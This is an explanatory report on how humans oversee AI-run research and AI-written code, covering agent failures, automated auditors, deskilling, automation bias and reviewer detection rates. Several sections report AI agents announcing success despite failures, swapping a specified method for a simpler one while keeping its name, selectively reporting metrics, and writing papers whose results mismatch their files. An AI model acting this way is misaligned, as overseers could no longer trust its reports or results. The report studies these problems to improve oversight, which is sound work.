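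The order in which the instructions listed two metrics also affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid ways to weight accuracy, by shape and by colour, and added noise that lowered one score more than the other. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour-weighted score came first. The team found no sign that Agent Laboratory favoured the higher score. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither score in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, and used measures such as its own training error instead. A reader who has only the system's paper cannot tell that the instructions specified other metrics.

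A metric can be accurate but useless for answering the research question. One of Trehan and Chopra's projects tested whether a new planning method avoids disasters in unpredictable environments. The agents tried it on FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing a slippery grid without falling into holes. The new method and the baseline both had a catastrophe rate of 0.0. Those rates were accurate, but the game was too easy to show a difference between the methods.

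In a less obvious case, Meiklejohn's program built a detector for improvisation that treated the first and last ninety seconds of a track as composed and everything in between as the jam. In many songs, composed passages run past the opening ninety seconds, so the detector repeatedly counted changes within them as improvisation. Meiklejohn rejected it after an audit of 38 performances. Someone who knew the songs could hear this fault, which the statistics alone would not have exposed.

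### Code that departs from the written method

In four projects, Trehan and Chopra used six agents for planning and evaluation and a coding agent, Claude Code, to run the experiments. Three of the projects failed. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the fourth as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions.

The pair describe six recurring failures. The agents used old software libraries and data formats that were common in their training data, even when told to use others. They replaced difficult methods with simpler ones. In long tasks they lost track of earlier decisions, so settings changed between experiments. They announced success despite obvious failures and lacked the unwritten know-how of a field. They also designed experiments that could not support a conclusion, including one run with a single seed.

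Replacing the method, which Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, is the hardest of these flaws to see from outside. The planning project was supposed to train a model of a random environment together with a search through possible futures. The agent's code was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. The agent treated the delay as an error to fix and rewrote the training script around a simpler, standard method, but the project kept its original name. If the experiment had worked, the paper might have reported a gain from a search that the code no longer performed.

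Sometimes the code itself contains a warning. In another project, the agent described its file in a comment as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation", meaning a bare minimum version. In the planning project, an evaluation agent noticed that the algorithm no longer matched its name. An expert whom Trehan and Chopra consulted had also expected the original idea for that project to be hard to build, and a reviewer who knows this can ask why the agent managed it so quickly. These observations come from four ideas tried with models from 2025, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure how often each failure occurs.

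Code can also diverge from the method without the agent changing anything. An engineer writing for O'Reilly, the technical publisher, left an autoresearch agent to run 40 experiments overnight. The machine also had a linter, a tool that checks source code and can correct it automatically. Each time the agent saved the training script, the linter changed one learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent checked the recorded changes to the script, not the file that ran, so its records showed 0.5 for experiments that used 0.3.

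The runs finished and produced plausible numbers. The agent kept proposing ideas and logging results, and about four hours of computation were lost. The engineer started reading the logs only because experiments 30 to 38 had yielded no improvement. The scores were real but were matched to the wrong settings, so any conclusion about which learning rate worked best would have been wrong. A reviewer reading the diff would also have seen 0.5, and could have caught the discrepancy only by comparing the file before and after it was saved, or by having the program print its settings as it ran.

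A written rule does not prevent such departures. After the improvisation detector failed, Meiklejohn gave the program a new method that explicitly rejected the ninety-second rule and required boundaries chosen for each song. The program's first implementation used ninety seconds again. Later analyses reused the resulting measurements, which spread the error to figures and two draft blog posts. Meiklejohn then deleted the abandoned work from the project folder, but 1,120 generated files remained elsewhere in storage, and a later analysis loaded 131 of them to calculate a threshold. By luck, removing them barely changed the result.

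### How much of this shows in the paper

Logs and code helped Luo and colleagues' automated auditor more with some flaws than with others. For each flaw, the team assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw.

| Flaw | Found from paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms from paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
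| Leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

When the auditor had only the paper, it flagged leakage more often in sound projects than in flawed ones. The extra material improved detection of leakage the most, which makes sense for a flaw that consists of a few lines of code. Selection on test results remained the hardest flaw to find, because the auditor has to compare the reported run with all the runs that the paper leaves out.

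These detection rates may overstate how well the auditor would do in practice. The two systems produced too few cases of leakage and metric misuse, so the team planted some and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. An accidental leak might leave a less clear record. The auditor also had instructions on which flaw to look for. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when flaws are rare. With logs and code, the auditor found an average of 78% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. At those rates, if one project in ten had a given flaw, only about 22% of the auditor's alarms would be correct, and a person would have to sort out the rest.

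Luo and colleagues tested systems that ran on 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Newer agents do better on some of these points, but other problems persist. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, finds that the four most common failures are rarer in stronger agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which about half of the reasoning records analysed contained untested claims, and agents rarely revised their beliefs in response to evidence.

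Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three newer agents write 117 computer science papers, then compared each paper with the files behind it. The reported results did not match those files in 5% of the papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% of those by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% of those by Kimi Code with K2.5. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average dropped by 0.85.

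Codex had the fewest mismatches, but many of its papers relied on experiments too small to support a conclusion, often with one small dataset and a single model. The numbers in such a paper can be genuine and the code can do what the text says, so comparing the text with the code won't reveal the problem. To catch it, the reviewer has to know how much evidence that kind of claim needs.

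## How reviewers lose skill and attention

A reviewer can miss a flaw because they don't recognise it or because they don't look. Suppose an agent's script causes leakage by selecting features before the cross-validation loop instead of inside it. A reviewer who has lost the relevant skill reads the code and sees nothing wrong, while an inattentive reviewer who would recognise the leakage only glances at the results table. Both approve the script, so a laboratory that counts only missed flaws cannot tell whether its reviewers lack skill or attention.

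The two reviewers need different remedies. The deskilled reviewer needs practice building and debugging experiments, and extra time with the script won't help much. The inattentive reviewer already knows what a course on leakage would teach, and needs fewer things to watch or a prompt to look at that line. Writing on AI oversight often merges the two problems. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, list deskilling, reduced vigilance and overreliance together under the heading "Critical skills degrade".

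### Skill that fades without use

Bainbridge held that operators keep their knowledge only through frequent use and feedback, and she compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and then ignored. Writing experiments provides both. A researcher who traces an implausibly high score to duplicated examples has applied what they know about leakage and learned whether they were right. A reviewer who approves a leaky experiment may never find out, because the inflated score looks like success. On Bainbridge's account, reviewing keeps some knowledge in use but is a poor way to correct it.

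The loss of skill may take years to show. The first people to monitor automated plants relied on skill from their earlier manual work, and reviewers may be doing the same. If so, a laboratory whose senior staff wrote code for a decade could review well for some time after they stop writing it, but its record in those years would be a poor guide to how their successors will do. Passing a problem to someone more senior does not solve this because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a supervisor who has not been practising cannot take over either.

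da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, make the same argument about automated chemistry laboratories. Experienced scientists can draw on years of manual work, such as knowing how a pipette feels when something is off, while newcomers may never gain that knowledge. They expect experienced scientists to lose it eventually too. Theirs is an opinion article, and it measures neither effect.

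Their main example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature*, which had published the work, later issued a correction. The episode is good evidence that specialists can catch errors in automated research, but it does not show whether automation had weakened anyone's skills.

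### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

Attention can fail within a single shift. Bainbridge cited experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Plant managers often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could fill in a mandatory checklist just as inattentively. The half-hour limit applies better to someone watching a live training run than to someone reading a diff, who can take a break and come back.

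Complacency is a failure to check a system that has been working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch for failures in an automated system during a simulated flight task. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. When they had other tasks at the same time, they missed more failures if the system had been consistently reliable. Complacency therefore seems to depend on how people divide their attention, and a researcher who reviews one experiment at a time should be less prone to it than one who runs six agents in parallel.

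Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem that the system did not flag or to follow a wrong instruction. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do.

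The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. In another six cases the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

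Excessive trust does not explain these errors. The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they failed to check it. So a reviewer who sincerely says that agents make plenty of mistakes may still not be checking for them.

The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An organisation that tracked only the total would conclude that the aid worked, and would not see that people had become more than thirteen times as likely to miss an event when the aid failed.

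Professional pilots make such errors too, and telling them they are accountable may not help. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The team later reanalysed the data and found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an organisation could produce the feeling. A rule that a named researcher must sign off each AI-run experiment resembles the formal accountability that had no significant effect on the pilots.

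Training seems to offer little protection. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects both experts and novices, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a more recent trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

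Some people understand the evidence and still defer to the machine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that one reason is that experts who overrule an AI and turn out to be wrong have to defend the decision, so agreeing can feel safer. Neither practice nor a lighter workload would remove this problem, so organisations need to change what they reward.

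Software developers who supervise agents report similar habits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts would let through flaws common in machine learning experiments, where an agent may abandon its plan but keep the project's name, and leaky code passes every test. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI slightly outside their own field, for example when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

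### Experienced doctors who worked with AI

The strongest direct evidence of decline among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on.

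The team compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software's introduction to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without AI. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. In examinations done with AI, the rate was 25.3%, so AI appeared to help compared with unaided examinations from the same months. The rate with AI was still lower than the rate before its introduction,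 but that difference could be due to chance.

A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, argued that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths even if AI had no effect. The team had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those early rates were partly due to luck.

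Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. Despite the word "deskilling" in their title, Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suppose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The best-known study of deskilling may therefore have mostly measured attention, since a doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker may search less thoroughly without it but still recognise any growth they look at.

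A Norwegian trial supports that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (June 2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

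| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while AI was in use on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after its removal |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after its removal |

The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant change in any phase. Three of the six did worse after the AI phase than before it, and three did better. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. But after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, their final rate was about the same as their first, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software.

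Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If a decline disappears once the AI is gone, it would be a change of habit, since lost knowledge should take longer to recover. The trial could also have missed a real decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

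Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which adenoma detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the software. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by using the software.

Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and classed the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. His review does not mention the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June. That trial makes the case for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy weaker than his review suggests.

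### How far the colonoscopy evidence applies to research

No study appears to have followed the ability of machine learning researchers or experienced software engineers to check experiments over time. The evidence consists of studies of other professions and individual accounts, such as those from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who say they no longer write or read code. Trials of novices who learn to program with AI test whether people acquire the skill in the first place, rather than whether experienced people lose it.

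The Norwegian result is only weak reassurance for research, because the doctors had little opportunity to lose their skill. Doctors who use the software still steer the camera, look at the whole bowel and decide what to remove, so they keep practising nearly all of the colonoscopy. A researcher whose agents write the code, run it and interpret the curves has given up much more practice.

On the other hand, a doctor has to spot a growth while the camera is moving and can miss it by looking in a slightly different place, but a reviewer can reread a script the next day. If the Polish doctors' decline came from a change in how they searched the image, it may have no close equivalent in reading code.

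The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, and did worse on the days without. Researchers who rely on agents for most tasks and occasionally check something important unaided are in a partly similar position. Unlike the Norwegian doctors, they are unlikely to go months without AI while their old habits return.

### The case that skills shift

Some clinicians reject the idea that AI simply erodes skill. In a 2025 letter that shares its title with the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably does it and give more attention to the rest. A doctor might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel.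 Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

The letter contains no measurements of any skill that improved. The Polish team noted in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues that pilots who rely heavily on automation have lost some manual flying skill, but they described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

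Researchers who direct agents lose some skills but could plausibly gain others. Someone who sees the results of hundreds of runs a week may develop a good sense of which scores are plausible, which plans tend to fail and how often a small improvement repeats with a second seed. People who ran a few experiments a month by hand had less chance to learn this. Some flaws, such as reporting only the luckiest of many runs, can be found only by comparing runs.

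Bainbridge's argument gives this view some support. She thought that operators who dealt with frequent alarms would get plenty of practice in controlling the plant and thinking about it as part of their normal work. Agents that fail often may keep their reviewers in practice in the same way. She concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the greatest investment in training people. By the same logic, reviewers would get less practice as agents improved, and the remaining errors would probably be harder to find.

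Reviewers may also retain enough knowledge by reading code. Plant operators needed fine control and timing, which fade without practice, but a reviewer only has to recognise a bad data split, not write a good one quickly from memory. The weak point in this argument is feedback, because a reviewer who reads a lot of code but seldom learns which approvals were mistaken could become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

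AI can sometimes supply that feedback. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. If the AI did help, it may be because the software immediately marks growths the trainee has overlooked. A coding agent could teach reviewers in a similar way if they judged the experiment first and then saw an independent analysis of its faults. Reviewers who read the agent's confident summary first don't get this test of their own judgement.

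Finally, some inattention is a sensible economy of effort. Let p be the probability that an experiment has a serious flaw, d the probability that a check finds it, L the hours lost if nobody does, and c the hours that the check takes. Checking saves time on average only if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a one-hour check finds half of all serious flaws, and a missed flaw wastes 20 hours of later work. The check then saves time on average only if more than one experiment in ten has a serious flaw. If agents make serious errors in one experiment in fifty, a reviewer who skips the check is using time well, even though some flaws will get through. If other teams build on the result and a missed flaw wastes 200 hours, the threshold drops to one in a hundred, and the same reviewer should check.

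In practice, reviewers know c fairly well but have to guess the rest. They can estimate p only from flaws that someone has found, and people find silent flaws least often. A reviewer who uses this estimate to decide how much to check will therefore tend to check too little, and will see few errors that would reveal the problem.

### Evidence that would separate these explanations

A laboratory could distinguish loss of skill from loss of attention by testing the same reviewers under two conditions. In one, they would receive flawed experiments mixed in with their ordinary work. In the other, they would have ample time and be told to look for a particular kind of flaw, such as leakage.

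| Explanation | Flaws in ordinary work | Same kinds of flaw, with time and a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Reviewers miss them | Reviewers still miss many |
| Lost attention | Reviewers miss them | Reviewers find most |
| Shifted skill | Reviewers miss errors in single lines but find problems across runs | The same pattern remains |
| Sensible economy | Reviewers miss cheap flaws and find costly ones | Reviewers find both |

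A single round of tests would show how well reviewers perform now, but not whether they used to perform better. To measure any decline, the laboratory would have to repeat the tests over a year or more and compare researchers who had delegated their coding with similar researchers who still wrote some experiments themselves. Ideally it would assign researchers to the groups at random, because those who choose to keep writing code may already be better reviewers. It could also vary the amount of practice separately from the number of agents each person supervises, which would help show which remedy works.

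Such a study would need about 385 reviewed flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. If each person reviewed ten flaws, each group would need about 39 people, and somewhat more because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other. A large laboratory has enough research staff for this, but it can no longer measure the earlier skill of any researcher who stops writing code before the first test.

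## How often people catch flaws in AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how often people notice silent defects in an agent's code. In its laboratory experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and noticed another four but failed to fix them.

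### Six tasks with a coding agent

Each task was to produce a single function that a gym might use, such as one that adds up members' charges. The researchers controlled the agent's code, which was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it passed the supplied checks but had a hidden defect. In the remaining two, it visibly failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reread the full requirements, edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, then did three more.

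The detection rate depended heavily on the defect. In a task to merge overlapping class bookings for a room, the agent's code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it joined two back-to-back classes into one. Only one of 12 participants fixed this. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 participants fixed that. The 39% average is for these six defects, and would change with a different set.

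Adding reviewers would be a more reliable way to catch the billing defect than the booking defect. If each reviewer independently had a three-in-four chance of catching the billing defect, at least one of five reviewers would almost always catch it. If each had a one-in-twelve chance of catching the booking defect, all five would still miss it about 65% of the time.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did before they handed in faulty code. The 43 failures break down as follows.

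| Where checking stopped | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often it could not have exposed the defect. In the billing task, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the defect. To find it, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and know that the balance should be zero. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might go wrong.

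Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks then, but they recognised defects more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant who had failed a task in the first round concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". The first-round rate may therefore be a better guide to ordinary work, in which people don't expect planted errors.

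### Proficiency, confidence and recent failures

Participants who rated their Python skill higher tended to catch more defects. The six beginners caught 16.7% (two of 12), the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1% (eight of 14). The correlation was modest (0.34, p = 0.041), and the beginner and advanced groups were tiny. If every task is treated as independent, their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 5% to 45% for beginners and 33% to 79% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

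Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the defect. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect. A laboratory that asked reviewers to flag work they felt unsure about would have missed most of these errors.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the task they got right. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer figure includes repair time. Eye movements and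 heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. This would fit the theory that people stop checking a system that works well. It would also mean that people reviewing agents that rarely fail visibly get few reminders to look closely.

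The evidence for this effect is thin. The 9.1% comes from six people, and two more successes would have raised it to 27%. Those six always got the silent defect as the last of the three tasks in a round, so they may have been tired or in a hurry. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was, but they also call it only suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

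Reviewers of AI-run experiments might do better or worse than these participants, whose average age was 25 and who needed only basic Python to take part. Professional researchers know their field better and have more at stake, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But the participants had complete written requirements and could test a suspicion within seconds by running an example. A researcher who suspects leakage may have to rebuild the data split and retrain the model, and has no specification that gives the correct score.

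### Judging code by reading it

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill with more people. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-written assertions instead of the full code, because assertions are much shorter.

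The programmers rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions, and they also rejected 26% of the correct ones. If half of all assertions were incorrect, about 65% of their rejections would be right. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

People's accuracy on correct and incorrect assertions differed most for a function that returned the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion raised an error on some correct answers when the first list contained the same element twice. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. In a follow-up, ten programmers worked through examples aloud. Many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which exposes a missing condition more readily than faulty logic. When programmers rejected an assertion, they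 had usually worked through an input that would make it fail.

Some assertions came with an AI-written comment in plain English, but these comments did not make programmers more accurate overall. When a comment left out a condition, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. Reviewers who read an agent's summary alongside its code may face a similar problem, since a summary has to leave things out.

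Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy, which counts against the link between proficiency and detection in *Looks Fine to Me*. The two tasks may draw on different abilities. Participants who worked with the agent spent several minutes on each task and could run tests, so they could use their knowledge of what tends to go wrong. Those who judged assertions spent about two minutes on each and mainly had to follow the logic. But the link in *Looks Fine to Me*, the smaller study, was only just statistically significant and could also be due to chance.

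In the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and had other contractors review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each item and could run the code, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than the language models of the time did. The team attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Those models are now long out of date. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, though they also rejected 14% to 16% of correct ones.

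### Review of AI-written code in ordinary projects

Researchers can calculate a detection rate when they plant the flaws themselves, because they know how many there are. They cannot do so in field studies of ordinary projects, where nobody knows the total, but they can record what reviewers do and which flaws are found later.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by humans, so the low overall rate does not show that people neglect code because an AI wrote it.

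The content of the comments did differ. On the agents' pull requests in those projects, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on pull requests by humans. Duma and colleagues counted most of the rest as human review, but that category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Counting comments can therefore overstate how much code people evaluate, although it also misses reviews that leave no comment.

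Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, yet they reported largely the same range of checks for both. The students in Skitka's study similarly knew that their automated aid made mistakes but often failed to check it.

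Later corrections to merged code give some indication of what reviewers missed. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated analyser to compare code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, and found that the fixes had introduced new problems. Most concerned poor structure, but some were bugs, often severe ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which people changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but more often to correct it than to adapt it to new needs.

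By contrast, He and colleagues found that bug fixes were not disproportionately common after AI-written changes at the business software company they studied. All such measures miss silent flaws that nobody has found.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some took the shortcut of treating test results as a guarantee that it was correct. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed the supplied tests. The developers also set rules for the agent in advance, worked on plans with it and watched it run, which gave them chances to catch errors before the final review. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and interviews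 cannot measure how many errors these habits caught.

People who cannot read code have to rely on tests and monitors. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied an operator with no formal software engineering training who used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She could test whether a page worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were not counted.

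The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had failures recreated to see whether the tests caught them. This is one person's experience with one system, but it suggests that someone without programming skill can ask good questions about the evidence. The same questions apply to an AI-run experiment, where a reassuring line in a log may show only that a step finished.

### How scientists check AI-written code

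Scientists who program resemble the reviewers of AI-run experiments more than professional developers do, because scientists often don't know in advance what the right result looks like. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 written accounts in which researchers each described one task they had done with AI and how they decided the output was acceptable. Many described more than one method.

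| How researchers checked the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

Running the code, the most common check, finds crashes but not silent flaws such as data leakage, where the script runs without errors and produces a plausible plot. Comparing the output with a known result would catch more flaws, but this is impossible when the result is new. People may have made checks they didn't think to mention in their accounts, so the lower figures are probably underestimates.

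More experienced programmers described much the same checks as less experienced ones. The more experienced programmers may still have done the checks better, since two people can both "inspect the output" and notice different things. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported, but was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task.

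The accounts come from a 2025 survey, mostly of people at American universities. About six in ten used ChatGPT as their main tool, and few worked with agents that run whole experiments. *More code, less validation* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same survey, examined what predicted whether 868 scientists who program felt more productive with AI. The strongest predictor was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once, though it explained only about a tenth of the variation. Scientists who used practices such as testing and code review less also tended to feel more productive. The survey did not measure whether any of the code was correct, so these scientists may have been right about their productivity.

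### What the results say about Bainbridge's claim

Bainbridge argued that people need to know how to do a task in order to monitor it, and that this knowledge fades once the task is automated. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some support to the claim about monitoring. People who rated their Python skill higher fixed more silent defects, and most failures occurred because the participant never tested the requirement that the code violated. Choosing that test takes some knowledge of how such code goes wrong. Experience with agents showed no benefit, which also fits her argument, because supervising a system gives little practice at the task itself. But with 36 participants, the study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time, so it cannot rule out a useful benefit. The larger study by Kaufman and colleagues found no effect of experience, which is evidence against her argument.

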